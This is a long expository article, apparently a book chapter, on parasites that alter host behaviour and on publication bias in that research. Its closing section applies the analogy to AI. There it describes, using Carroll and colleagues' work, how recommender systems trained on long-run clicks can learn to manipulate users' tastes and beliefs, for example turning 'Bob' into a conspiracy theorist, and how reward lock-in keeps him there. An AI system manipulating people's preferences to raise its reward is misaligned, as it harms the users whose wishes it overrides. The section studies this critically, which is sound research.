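A difference between the two groups may have a cause other than the infection. A third factor, such as age or poverty, may affect both infection and behaviour (confounding). The behaviour may also have led to the infection (reverse causation). In the American Society for Microbiology's *Toxoplasma Made Me Do It* (2026), the microbiologist Laura Knoll points out that people who like risks may catch the parasite by drinking unfiltered water or eating undercooked meat. Antibodies are also an imperfect sign of a current infection. Johnson and Koshy cite an autopsy study that found no trace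 of the parasite in patients who had antibodies and abnormal behaviour.

Cats hardly ever eat people, so the parasite now gains nothing by making a person easier to catch. Any effect in people is more plausibly a by-product of illness or of whatever the parasite does in rodents. Gering, Laubach and colleagues (2021), in *Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids*, call the latter "collateral manipulation". Illness may explain why infected sea otters are more vulnerable to sharks. Yong (2016), in *Does a Brain Parasite Make Chimps Morbidly Attracted to Leopards?*, attributes this to brain inflammation.

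### Cat urine and Prague students

Jaroslav Flegr, a biologist at Charles University in Prague, has argued since the 1990s that the infection changes people's behaviour. In *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans*, his group asked 34 infected and 134 uninfected students to sniff urine from cats, tigers, hyenas, dogs and horses, with a strong and a weak sample from each species. The students rated each sample's pleasantness from 1 to 7, without knowing which animal it came from or whether they were infected. Because some people rate everything harshly, the group converted each rating into standard deviations above or below that student's own average.

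Infected men rated the strong cat sample 0.25 on average, compared with −0.18 for uninfected men. Infected women rated it lower than uninfected women did, at −0.36 compared with 0.13. This difference between the sexes in how infection related to ratings was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0025). For men and women together, infection made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.73).

The contrast depends on 15 infected men and 17 infected women. It did not appear with the weak cat sample (*p* = 0.49) or with either tiger sample, although infected rats had preferred the odour of wild cats. The result remains significant after a correction for testing ten samples. But the group ran four tests on each sample, looking for an overall effect of infection and for one that differed by sex, in both the pleasantness and the intensity of the smell. Correcting for all 40 tests would raise the *p*-value to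 about 0.10.

The rodent experiments also don't predict opposite effects in men and women, since infected rodents of both sexes have lost their aversion to cat odour. Flegr's group had seen such reversals in earlier studies, where infected men dressed less tidily than uninfected men, and infected women more tidily than uninfected women. The group suggests that infection causes mild long-term stress, which men and women handle differently. This explanation makes the reversal less arbitrary, but a theory that allows effects in either direction is also easier to confirm by chance.

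### Twenty-seven outcomes in Dunedin

Students who volunteer for a study of toxoplasmosis may be unusual. Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016), in *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, avoided this problem by using a study that had followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. They had usable blood samples from 837 of them at age 38, and 236 of these had antibodies. They compared the two groups on 27 outcomes:

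| Area | Outcomes | Largest difference, infected v. uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric disorders | schizophrenia, major depression | none clear |
| Impulse control | self-injury, suicide attempts, accident claims, convictions (any, violent, driving) | suicide attempts: 3.4% v. 1.3% (*p* = 0.06) |
| Personality | five traits, rated by people who knew the participant | none clear |
| Cognition | 14 scores for intelligence, attention, speed and memory | words recalled after a delay: 8.8 v. 9.3 (*p* = 0.04) |

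Only the memory result met the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Even if infection affected none of these outcomes, 27 tests would produce one or two such results on average. Infected people reacted no more slowly than the others, although Flegr's group had reported slower reactions.

About 30 per cent of infected people had a criminal conviction, compared with 23 per cent of uninfected people. Sex confounded this comparison, because men were more often infected and also commit more crimes. Once Sugden and colleagues allowed for sex and time spent in New Zealand, chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

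Sugden and colleagues calculated that their sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.1, which here corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2. Their study therefore counts against moderate effects on personality or intelligence, but it could have missed smaller ones. Infected people did slightly worse on 11 of the 14 cognitive scores, typically with a *d* of about 0.1. This pattern is consistent with a small effect, but it is weak evidence for one because the scores overlap and the analysis adjusted for sex but not social class.

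The study is much less informative about rare outcomes such as schizophrenia, the disorder that researchers have most often linked to *Toxoplasma*. Only 24 of the 837 people had schizophrenia, and another 13 with the diagnosis had no usable blood result.

### Schizophrenia

Studies of schizophrenia usually report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of the disorder among infected people by the odds among uninfected people. A ratio of 1 means no association. An early meta-analysis found a ratio of 2.73, and a later one, with 42 studies of schizophrenia, found 1.81. Johnson and Koshy report that the ratio falls to 1.43 after adjusting for age and for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If 10 in 1,000 uninfected people had schizophrenia, a ratio of 1.43 would mean about 14 in 1,000 infected people did. For comparison, they give ratios of 2.93 for cannabis use and 9.31 for a history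 of schizophrenia in the mother's family.

Older people are more likely to have antibodies because they have had more time to catch the parasite. *Seroepidemiology of Toxoplasma gondii Infection in Psychiatric Inpatients and Healthy Controls* (Zakerzadeh Khoshroudi, Shahini and colleagues, 2026) found antibodies in 5 per cent of Iranian participants aged 20 or under and 72 per cent of those over 50. The study matched 100 psychiatric inpatients with 100 healthy people of the same sex and age group. The patients had antibodies slightly less often (39 per cent against 47), but only 18 of them had schizophrenia or a related psychosis, so the result hardly changes the pooled estimate. A Romanian study, *Seroprevalence and Associated Risk Factors of Toxoplasma gondii*, found antibodies more often in patients (69 per cent of 98) than in blood donors (51 per cent of 98). Blood donors are healthier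 than the general population, which may explain some of the gap.

Reverse causation is plausible too, because a serious mental illness can change what people eat and how they live, so some studies have looked for antibodies before the diagnosis. Among American military personnel, those with antibodies had 1.24 to 1.50 times the odds of a later diagnosis, depending on the statistical model. *From cats to cortex* cites a Danish birth cohort in which the risk roughly doubled, after allowing for social class and circumstances around birth. These studies make reverse causation less likely, but they do not rule out an upbringing that raises the risk of both infection and illness.

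In *Does Toxoplasma gondii infection have a causal impact on human psychopathology?*, Pang, Valente and colleagues (2026) used Mendelian randomization to try to avoid confounding. Some genetic variants make a person more likely to have antibodies to *Toxoplasma*. Children inherit their parents' variants at random, so people with and without these variants should have similar diets, incomes and temperaments. If the infection causes schizophrenia, people with these variants should have schizophrenia slightly more often.

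Pang and colleagues used 25 genetic variants associated with having Toxoplasma antibodies and 76 associated with antibody levels. They found no sign that infection increases risk-taking or the risk of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or addiction. They also found no effect in the reverse direction. Their upper limit on the odds ratio for schizophrenia was 1.18. This is lower than the estimates from antibody studies, but the two aren't directly comparable because Pang's figure is for a genetic tendency to become infected. A variant might also raise antibody levels by strengthening the immune response, without putting more parasites in the brain. The result makes a large causal effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible, as is one limited to a particular phase of the infection.

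### Accidents, suicide and risk

In the best-known study of risk-taking, Flegr's group found that infected people in the Czech Republic had 2.65 times the odds of a traffic accident (95 per cent interval 1.76 to 4.01). The evidence on suicide attempts is broader. *Toxoplasma gondii, Suicidal Behavior, and Intermediate Phenotypes for Suicidal Behavior* (Postolache, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2021) reviews three meta-analyses, which found that people with antibodies had 39 to 57 per cent higher odds of an attempt. The largest study covered about 45,000 Danish mothers and measured antibodies in blood samples from their newborn babies. Of the women who later harmed themselves, 34 per cent had antibodies, compared with 27 per cent of the others. The Dunedin study also found a higher rate of suicide attempts among people with antibodies, but there were only eight cases in each group.

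Infection came before self-harm in the Danish study, so the self-harm cannot have caused the infection. But an impulsive temperament could have led to both. Postolache and colleagues accept that nobody has shown causation and call for randomised trials of treatment.

Results for other kinds of risk are mixed. The American Society for Microbiology mentions a study of more than 16,000 Danish women in which infected women were more likely to become entrepreneurs. But *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction* cites a study of women that found no association between infection and financial risk-taking in experimental games.

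Flegr and Webster think that many of these associations reflect real effects. Latifi and Flegr (2025) note in *Beyond Latency* that personality differences were larger in people who had been infected longer, which is hard to explain if personality had led to the infection. Webster points to the cysts in the brain and suggests that an infection with subtle effects in a rat, which lives two or three years, may do more harm in a person who carries it for decades.

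Traffic accidents do not follow the same pattern, which weakens the argument from duration. The risk of an accident was highest in people with the most antibodies, and antibody levels fall with time since infection. Latifi and Flegr suggest that high levels may indicate a more intense infection, or that drivers learn to compensate over the years. Either may be true, but the hypothesis is then consistent with effects that either grow or shrink over time.

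Sceptics object that the more than 200 papers on the subject tested many outcomes, often in small samples. Johnson and Koshy observe that small positive studies are numerous, while negative results come mainly from large surveys. The winner's curse would produce this pattern even without a real effect. The objection is strongest for personality and reaction times, which showed no clear difference in the Dunedin study. It is weaker for schizophrenia and suicide attempts, where the association has appeared in many samples and the dispute is mainly about its cause.

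### Hyenas, wolves and chimpanzees

Wild animals still meet large cats, so field studies can examine encounters that laboratory experiments leave out. Gering and colleagues used three decades of observations of spotted hyenas in Kenya, where lions are a leading cause of hyena deaths. The eight infected cubs came closer to lions than the seven uninfected cubs, but infection made no detectable difference among 109 older hyenas.

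The group also knew whether 11 of the hyenas had been infected as cubs and how they died. Lions had killed all five of the infected ones and one of the six others (*p* = 0.01). Across all 33 hyenas with a known cause of death, the difference was not statistically significant. The cubs' results suggest that infection does serious harm, but nearly every cub was observed in only one encounter with lions, and a cub that follows a bold mother towards lions may come closer to them and also pick up more of their oocysts. The benefit to the parasite is also doubtful, because lions rarely eat the hyenas they kill.

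Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues (2022), in *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, tested 229 wolves in Yellowstone National Park for *Toxoplasma*. Infection was more common in wolves whose territory overlapped areas of high cougar density. Infected wolves had about 12 times the odds of leaving their pack and 46 times the odds of becoming a pack leader. These estimates are extremely imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 1.3 to about 100 for leaving and just under 1 to more than 2,000 for leadership. Infection did not predict whether wolves approached people, or whether other wolves or people killed them.

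A more serious problem is that the study compared infected wolves later in life with uninfected wolves earlier in life. A wolf that tests positive will stay infected, but one that tests negative may catch the parasite soon afterwards. To be certain of each wolf's infection status, Meyer and colleagues therefore counted what infected wolves did after their test and what uninfected wolves did before it. If a pup tested negative, the study did not count whether it later led a pack. The analysis adjusted for how long each wolf was observed but not for its age during that time. At the time of the test, leaders were infected slightly less often than subordinates (24 per cent against 30), which is not what one would expect if infection made wolves into leaders.

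*Morbid attraction to leopard urine in Toxoplasma-infected chimpanzees* (Poirotte, Kappeler and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 33 captive chimpanzees in Gabon, nine of them infected. The researchers put leopard urine around the enclosures, and infected animals approached and investigated it more often than uninfected ones. The two groups did not differ clearly in their response to urine from lions, tigers or people. Since leopards hunt chimpanzees, Poirotte and colleagues suggest that behavioural changes in infected people could be a legacy from a time when large cats hunted our ancestors.

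The Prague experiment fits this idea poorly, because infected students responded differently to the urine of house cats but not to that of tigers. Yong is also suspicious of an effect limited to leopards, since infected rodents respond to the urine of many kinds of cat. For that, the parasite would have to adjust its effect to each host's main predator. Latifi and Flegr speculate that a local strain may have adapted to chimpanzees and leopards. But The Wire points out that lions also prey on chimpanzees in south-eastern Senegal, so even the contrast between leopards and lions is weaker evidence than it seems.

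Only nine of the animals were infected, so the result may be a fluke. Alternatively, bolder chimpanzees may have been more likely to catch the parasite. Poirotte told The New York Times (2016) that testing the same animals before and after infection might separate these explanations, though this would be very hard to set up.

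## Other manipulative parasites, and why published effects shrank

Nobody has let cats hunt infected and uninfected rodents to see which they catch. With other hosts, researchers have come closer to observing how the parasite benefits. They have let wild birds feed on infected fish, and have watched crickets carry worms into water and ants die in places that suit a fungus. Some of these effects are striking, but published effects have tended to shrink over the years.

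### Killifish and the birds that eat them

*Euhaplorchis californiensis* is a fluke, a parasitic flatworm, that needs three hosts. It matures in fish-eating birds, which pass its eggs in their droppings. Snails on the mudflats swallow the eggs. Larvae leave the snails and infect killifish, small fish that live in Californian salt marshes. The larvae form cysts on the fish's brain, often more than a thousand in one fish. A bird that eats the fish completes the cycle.

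Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, put infected fish from one marsh into an aquarium with uninfected fish from a similar site about 30 kilometres away, where the snail does not live. They watched each fish for half an hour without knowing whether it was infected, and counted movements that a bird might notice, such as dashing to the surface or rolling so that a silvery side faced upwards. The 18 infected fish averaged 21 such movements, and the six uninfected fish averaged 5.3. Every infected fish made more of them than any uninfected fish.

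They then built two net pens in a lagoon and stocked each with 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish of the same average length. Herons and egrets could feed in one pen, while netting kept them out of the other. Lafferty and Morris counted the fish again after 20 days:

| | Infected fish | Uninfected fish |
|---|---|---|
| Covered pen, start and end | 95, 91 | 53, 50 |
| Open pen, start and end | 95, 44 | 53, 49 |
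| Estimated number eaten by birds | 47 of 91 | 1 of 50 |

The last row allows for the few fish that escaped or died of causes other than birds. From these numbers, Lafferty and Morris estimated that an infected fish was 31 times as likely to be eaten as an uninfected one. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) describe this as perhaps the strongest effect of its kind on record. An earlier review of eight studies had found that parasites increased predation by factors of 1.62 to 7.5.

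Birds almost certainly caught far more of the infected fish, but the ratio of 31 is imprecise because it depends on a single uninfected fish being eaten. If birds had eaten two, the ratio would have been roughly half as large. If they had eaten all four that went missing from the open pen, it would have been about ten.

The infected and uninfected fish also came from different places, so they may have differed in other ways. Lafferty and Morris could partly rule this out by comparing infected fish with each other, since these all came from one marsh. Birds ate 10 of the 45 fish with fewer than 1,400 cysts and 37 of the 46 with more. Even so, fish that behaved oddly to begin with might have picked up more parasites. Every infected fish they dissected after the aquarium test also had a second species of fluke in its liver, and that species needs to reach a bird too. Infecting healthy fish in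 the laboratory would have dealt with both problems, but Lafferty and Morris had tried this and failed.

A later group, Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023), succeeded in *Experimental infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a small cyathocotylid increase conspicuous behaviors*. They hatched killifish from eggs and randomly assigned each tank to receive the brain fluke, a different fluke that settles in muscle, or plain seawater. They exposed the fish to the brain fluke up to twice a week for about seven months, which imitates how wild fish accumulate parasites, and filmed them on three days.

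The brain fluke increased the total number of conspicuous movements 1.4-fold, compared with fourfold in 1996. This increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Across all 21 comparisons, including how much time the fish spent near the surface, the average increase was 1.8-fold. But averaging ratios gives increases too much weight. For example, a doubling and a halving cancel out, but their ratios average 1.25. When Weinersmith and colleagues averaged logarithms instead, which avoids this problem, the increase was 1.5-fold (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 2.0).

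Infection therefore seems to cause the behaviour, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The laboratory fish were juveniles about 2.2 centimetres long, while those in the pens averaged 6 centimetres. Other fish can eat a killifish that small, and a fluke eaten with it can no longer reach a bird, so selection may favour flukes that have little effect until the host has grown. The laboratory fish may also have been calmer. In 1996 the observers sat in the room and netted each fish after watching it, while the later group filmed by remote control from behind a curtain. That could matter because stress normally raises the activity of serotonin, a signalling molecule, in a killifish's brain, which can make the fish freeze. Infection weakens that response, so its main effect might appear only when a bird attacks.

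A third possibility is that several parasites together produced the larger effect in wild fish, which commonly carry at least 14 parasite species. The muscle fluke also made fish more conspicuous, by 1.7-fold on the logarithmic average, so a parasite does not have to live in the brain to have this effect. Weinersmith and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with birds, so the estimate of a 31-fold increase in predation still comes from one pair of pens and from naturally infected fish.

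### Crickets that enter water

Hairworms grow inside crickets and other land arthropods, but the adults live and mate in water. A worm that emerges on dry land will dry out. Hairworms don't depend on a predator eating their host, because they benefit as soon as the host enters the water.

In *Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?*, Thomas (2002) compared infected and uninfected wood crickets in the field and in the laboratory. Infected crickets were more likely to jump into water, but they did not seem to detect it from far away. Thomas suggested that infected crickets first wander erratically until they reach a stream, and that a second change then makes them go in.

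A simpler explanation would be that the worm makes its host thirsty. Coates, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms* by comparing infected house crickets with crickets that had gone without water. Each cricket walked into a Y-shaped maze with a trough of water at the end of one arm, a metre away. Neither group chose that arm more often than chance, which agrees with what Thomas saw.

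Both infected and thirsty crickets were more likely than healthy ones to touch the water in the trough. Thirsty crickets put their heads in, often for more than five seconds, but were no more likely than healthy crickets to climb in. Every infected cricket that touched the water went in completely. Infection changed the levels of 27 proteins in the crickets' blood, and dehydration changed 17 others.

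These results make thirst an unlikely cause. The evidence that infected crickets touched the water more often is not strong on its own (*p* = 0.044), but it agrees with the earlier experiments. The behaviour is also unlikely to be a defence against the worm, because entering water has no obvious benefit for a cricket, which may drown or meet a predator there. Coates and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is still largely unknown. Another proposal is that infection attracts the host to polarised light, which water reflects. This attraction may matter more for mantises in trees above a stream than for crickets on the ground.

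The parasites' family tree also provides evidence that this is an adaptation. Mermithids, the worms that made mosquito larvae sluggish in Wise de Valdez's experiment, belong to a different phylum from hairworms, but those that infect land arthropods also have to emerge into water or very wet ground. According to *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects*, their hosts seek water too, and the behaviour seems to have evolved separately in the two groups. Such independent origins were one of Poulin's four conditions.

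### Ants that die biting a leaf

Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* infect carpenter ants and must kill the ants to complete their life cycle. *Fungi That Infect Insects* describes the usual sequence. The infected ant leaves its companions, wanders erratically and climbs to about 25 centimetres above the soil. Between 11:00 and 14:00, it bites into a leaf or twig. It dies there, and the fungus later grows a fruiting body out of the ant's head.

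Most of what biologists know about this comes from field observation. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* reports that infected ants followed in the forest had repeated whole-body convulsions, which made them fall from the vegetation as they walked. Simple illness could explain the convulsions, but it is harder to explain the ants' bite on a leaf vein that way. Once the jaws have closed, the muscles that work them waste away, so the ant can't let go. *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* describes this damage and mentions 48-million-year-old fossil leaves with the same bite marks.

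What the ants bite also fits the fungus's needs. Infected ants mostly bite leaves in tropical forests, but they bite twigs in temperate forests, where the leaves would fall before the fungus finished growing. A reconstruction of the fungi's ancestry suggests that leaf biting came first and that twig biting evolved independently in different temperate regions. Neither illness nor a defence by the ant would readily produce this pattern.

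The behaviour is less precise than popular accounts suggest. Biting height varies with the species of ant. In one Amazonian reserve, *Metabarcoding reveals a hidden endophytic stage of the 'zombie-ant' fungus* recorded 19 infected insects, most of them ants, on mosses and similar plants, and other infected ants biting a wide range of surfaces. Field counts can also assume manipulation instead of testing for it. In Brazil, *Long-Term Disease Dynamics for a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies* treated every dead ant attached to a leaf as infected and manipulated, reasoning that healthy ants do not die like that. This is a sensible way to count cases, but it cannot show how often infected ants die elsewhere, or how much worse the fungus does when they do.

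### Thorny-headed worms

Biologists chose to study these cases because they are dramatic, so the cases are weak evidence about parasites in general. Thorny-headed worms are more useful because researchers have tested many species. The worms spend their early life in invertebrates, such as woodlice and shrimp-like amphipods, and mature in vertebrates, such as fish and birds. Lafferty and Morris describe an experiment in which starlings hunted woodlice in an aviary. Of the woodlice the birds ate, 59 per cent were infected, compared with 47 per cent of those on offer. By this measure, an infected woodlouse was about 1.6 times as likely to be eaten as an uninfected one, a much smaller effect than in killifish.

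*Magnitude and direction of parasite-induced phenotypic alterations* (Fayard, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues, 2020) pooled 279 estimates from 81 studies of 13 species of thorny-headed worm. On average, infection changed hosts moderately in the direction that should help the worm reach its next host. Some of the largest changes were in how easily predators caught hosts and in how hosts responded to stimuli, such as approaching something they normally avoid. Infection also tended to suppress reproduction and immunity, which may leave more energy for the worm.

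A young worm cannot yet infect its next host, so it dies if a predator eats its present one. In the most telling result, Fayard and colleagues found that infection with these young worms tended to change hosts in the opposite direction from infection with worms ready for the next host, and by a similar amount. Ordinary illness would be unlikely to protect a host from predators at first and then expose it to them once the worm was ready. The finding rests on few estimates, however, and Fayard and colleagues advise caution.

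### Effects that fell with the year of publication

If a field's results are unbiased, the effects it publishes should not become steadily larger or smaller over time, all else being equal. In 2000 Poulin tested whether this was true of research on host manipulation. He started with 114 comparisons between infected and uninfected hosts of parasitic worms, which he had collected years earlier for another purpose, and added 23 newer ones by searching four journals. For each of the 137 he calculated how much infection had changed behaviour, ignoring the direction.

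Next he ranked the comparisons by size and by year of publication, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that every newer effect was smaller than every older one. He repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Data | Number | Correlation with year |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 137 | −0.32 |
| Parasites that spread when a predator eats the host | 107 | −0.39 |
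| Parasites that spread in other ways | 30 | −0.16 |
| One average per study | 30 | −0.41 |
| Estimates of increased predation | 14 | −0.55 |

The row with one average per study matters because some studies contributed many comparisons, and a few large early studies could otherwise have produced the trend. The last row uses separate experiments, which measured the share of infected hosts that predators caught minus the share of uninfected hosts they caught. All the negative correlations were statistically significant except the one for parasites that spread in other ways (*p* = 0.39).

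Poulin took this exception as a sign that the manipulation hypothesis itself may have influenced which results were published. Researchers who study a parasite that needs a predator are usually testing that hypothesis and expect a particular result, while those who study other parasites are mostly describing the effects of disease. But effects may have been shrinking in both groups. A standard test for the difference between the two correlations, −0.39 and −0.16, gives a *p* of about 0.25 with these numbers of comparisons.

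### Why significant results exaggerate

Publication bias is the tendency of journals to publish statistically significant results more often, or sooner, than others. Poulin suspected that it was strong while the manipulation hypothesis was new and fashionable, and that it weakened after critics proposed other explanations around 1990. Weak results would then have become easier to publish. This fits his data, in which the smallest published effects became smaller over time.

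A change of this kind can lower published effects a great deal. Suppose infection really makes hosts bolder, with a *d* of 0.3, and many laboratories each test this with 20 infected and 20 uninfected animals. Chance will make some of their estimates too high and others too low. The standard error of *d*, which measures this scatter, is about √(2/20) = 0.32. With 40 animals, a result is significant at the usual threshold only if it is at least 2.02 standard errors from zero, which is a *d* of about 0.64 in either direction.

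An accurate estimate of 0.3 would therefore not be significant. Every significant positive result is at least twice the true value, even if each laboratory did its work perfectly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* explains, the significant estimates are not representative of all the estimates. Larger samples reduce the problem:

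| Animals per group | Smallest significant *d* | Chance of a significant positive result | Average *d* of those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 9% | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 15% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 32% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 56% | 0.40 |

*A true* d *of 0.3 in every row.*

If journals at first accepted only significant positive results from groups of 20, the average published *d* would be about 0.8. If they later accepted everything, the average of the new results would fall to 0.3, even though the parasites, the hosts and the quality of the experiments had not changed. Many of the *Toxoplasma* experiments used groups of about ten rodents, where only a very large observed effect is significant.

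### Easy cases first, or better methods

Selective publication cannot fully explain the decline Poulin found. All 14 estimates of increased predation were statistically significant, including the small recent ones, so the estimates did not shrink simply because journals had become more willing to print null results. Poulin thought the most likely reason was a change in the parasites under study. Thorny-headed worms, which seem to be especially good at changing their hosts' behaviour, supplied five of the first six estimates but only one of the last eight. Biologists may have started with the most spectacular cases, and later ones were unlikely to show effects as large.

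That explanation works less well for the 137 comparisons of behaviour. Effects shrank even within separate groups of worms, including thorny-headed worms (a correlation of −0.37 across 76 comparisons), roundworms (−0.37 across 37) and tapeworms (−0.79 across 12). Only flukes showed no decline, and they had just 12 comparisons. A shift from one group of worms to another therefore can't account for the trend, although researchers may have picked the most striking species within each group first.

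Better methods are a third possible explanation. Poulin doubted this because sample sizes, the only measure of quality he had, did not change significantly over the years. But sample size does not reflect whether observers knew which animals were infected, or whether the researchers had infected the animals themselves. Experimental infection might matter a lot, since the effect on the killifish's behaviour was much smaller once researchers controlled the infection. However, Weinersmith and colleagues cite a review in which only 10 per cent of recent studies of worms that spread through predation used experimental infections.

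Poulin questioned how large the effects of host manipulation are, not whether it exists. Of the three explanations, selective publication fits his behavioural data best, and the choice of easy cases fits the predation data best. In his earlier analysis, parasites with nothing obvious to gain from a change in host behaviour had the largest effects. Poulin suggested that publication bias might explain this too, but whatever the reason, a large effect on behaviour is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

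### Is the decline unusual?

Ecologists disagree about how common such declines are. In *Decline effects are rare in ecology*, Costello and Fox (2022) examined 466 meta-analyses, each pooling the studies on one question, and found a real trend over time, usually downward, in only about 5 per cent. Most apparent trends were regression to the mean. The first few studies of a question often give an extreme average by chance, in either direction, and later studies bring it back towards the true value.

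Yang, Lagisz and Nakagawa, in a comment also titled *Decline effects are rare in ecology*, objected that counting significant trends is a poor way to find small ones. A typical meta-analysis in the collection had only a 17 per cent chance of detecting a real decline. When they pooled the trends from all 466 meta-analyses, they found a small but consistent decline.

The two findings are compatible because published effects across ecology seem to be shrinking slowly, but few topics show a decline steep enough to stand out. In another sample, *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* (Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2023) found a significant decline in 13 of 87 meta-analyses from ecology and evolutionary biology. Host manipulation therefore appears to be among the minority of topics with a clear decline.

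Inflated individual results are much more widespread. Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues estimated that the average experiment had only a 15 per cent chance of detecting its target effect, the same as in the example with 20 animals per group, and that individual studies exaggerated effects about fourfold. Pooling studies did not fully solve the problem, since 33 of 50 meta-analyses with a significant overall effect were no longer significant after a correction for publication bias. The correction is uncertain because small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, such as a more intensive treatment. But a literature can exaggerate an effect for decades without a visible decline if journals' preference for significant results stays the same.

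## Recommender systems that gain by changing what users like

A hairworm benefits when its cricket enters water, so natural selection can favour worms that cause crickets to do this, even though no worm plans it. Training can favour AI systems that change people in much the same way. The simplest case is a recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user.

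Some recommenders are trained only to get a click on the next item. Others use reinforcement learning to get as many clicks as possible over a longer period. Suppose a woman with broad tastes clicks on 30 of every 100 videos a service shows her, because it is hard to predict what she will want on a given day. If she came to like mainly videos of car crashes, she would click on 50. Changing her tastes takes 200 crash videos, and she clicks on only 20 in 100 of those. The service therefore loses 20 clicks during the change, then gains 20 for every 100 videos after it. Training for the next click alone does not favour changing her tastes, but training for total clicks does if the period covers more than 300 videos.

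A recommender can learn to change users' tastes without being programmed to, because training reinforces whatever leads to more clicks, whether the videos changed the user's tastes or matched the ones she already had. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the possibility that a system manipulates people without its designers intending it.

### A reward that can change

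The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has no place for such a change, because it assumes that one fixed rule scores everything the system does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the model so that the person's standards can change and the system can influence them. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five elements:

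- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ (theta) is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T* is the transition rule. It gives the probability of each next world state and next cognitive state, based on the current ones and the system's action.
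- *R*<sub>θ</sub> is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. Each gives the score that a person in that state would assign to any action, including actions the system takes when the person is in a different state.

The last element lets the model represent a person's preferences about their own future. For example, someone can object now to what a system would show them later, even if they know they would enjoy it by then.

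Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The two versions of Bob score the actions very differently:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Altered Bob | 100 | −100 |

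Developers must decide which Bob's scores count. A recommender trained on clicks in effect uses the scores of whichever Bob is present at each step, because only he can click. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. Over *H* steps, known as the horizon, the two courses of action then earn:

always influence: −100 + 100(*H* − 1)

never influence: 10*H*

The original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, and the altered Bob scores each later one at 100. Over two steps, influencing him earns a total of 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and the gap keeps growing. The best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. The original Bob would score ten steps of this policy at −1,000.

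Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the scores are right, concluding that the altered Bob is happier and that the recommender has done him a favour assumes one can add up scores from different versions of a person, as if both used the same scale. The original Bob can't protect himself by giving conspiracy theories a much lower score, because the altered Bob could give them a much higher one. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that an ordinary training objective can reward a change the person would have rejected, not how often this happens.

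The model also treats a change in beliefs like a change in preferences, since both are part of the cognitive state, so it does not distinguish deceiving a person from changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues think it would be better to model beliefs separately where possible, but doubt that current methods of learning people's preferences can do this reliably.

### Testing for an incentive

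Whether a system influenced a user depends on how the user would have changed without it, so Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing. A policy influences the user if it makes their cognitive states develop differently than they would under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the user.

An older test uses the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues applied to reward tampering. In such a diagram, Bob's preferences lie on a path from the recommender's choice of content to its reward, so changing them can be a way to get more reward. To see whether it is, we check if the system could get a different score from that of its best policy if it could also set Bob's preferences directly.

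The two tests can give different results. Suppose developers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. Bob's preferences then have no effect on its reward, so the diagram shows no incentive to change them. But random recommendations may still change his tastes, and every policy that maximises the reward would produce such recommendations. Carroll and colleagues' definition counts this as an incentive for influence. Their definition therefore covers side effects as well as preference tampering, while the diagram identifies only cases where changing preferences itself raises the score.

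Carroll and colleagues prefer the wider definition because side effects can also be harmful. Removing the path from preferences to reward is enough to prevent this harm only if people's preferences are "stable", meaning that a system is unlikely to change them much unless doing so increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues cite a simulated recommender from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues in which preferences were not stable.

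### Locking in Bob's first preferences

The obvious way to remove the path is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts with his original views, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points at every step, however much he would later enjoy them, so the best policy is to leave him alone.

But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences. The recommender's reward is then 100 for each conspiracy theory it shows him and −100 for each step without one, so its best policy is to keep him as he is. If he returned to his original views, the recommender would do best to convert him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will keep asking for conspiracy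 theories.

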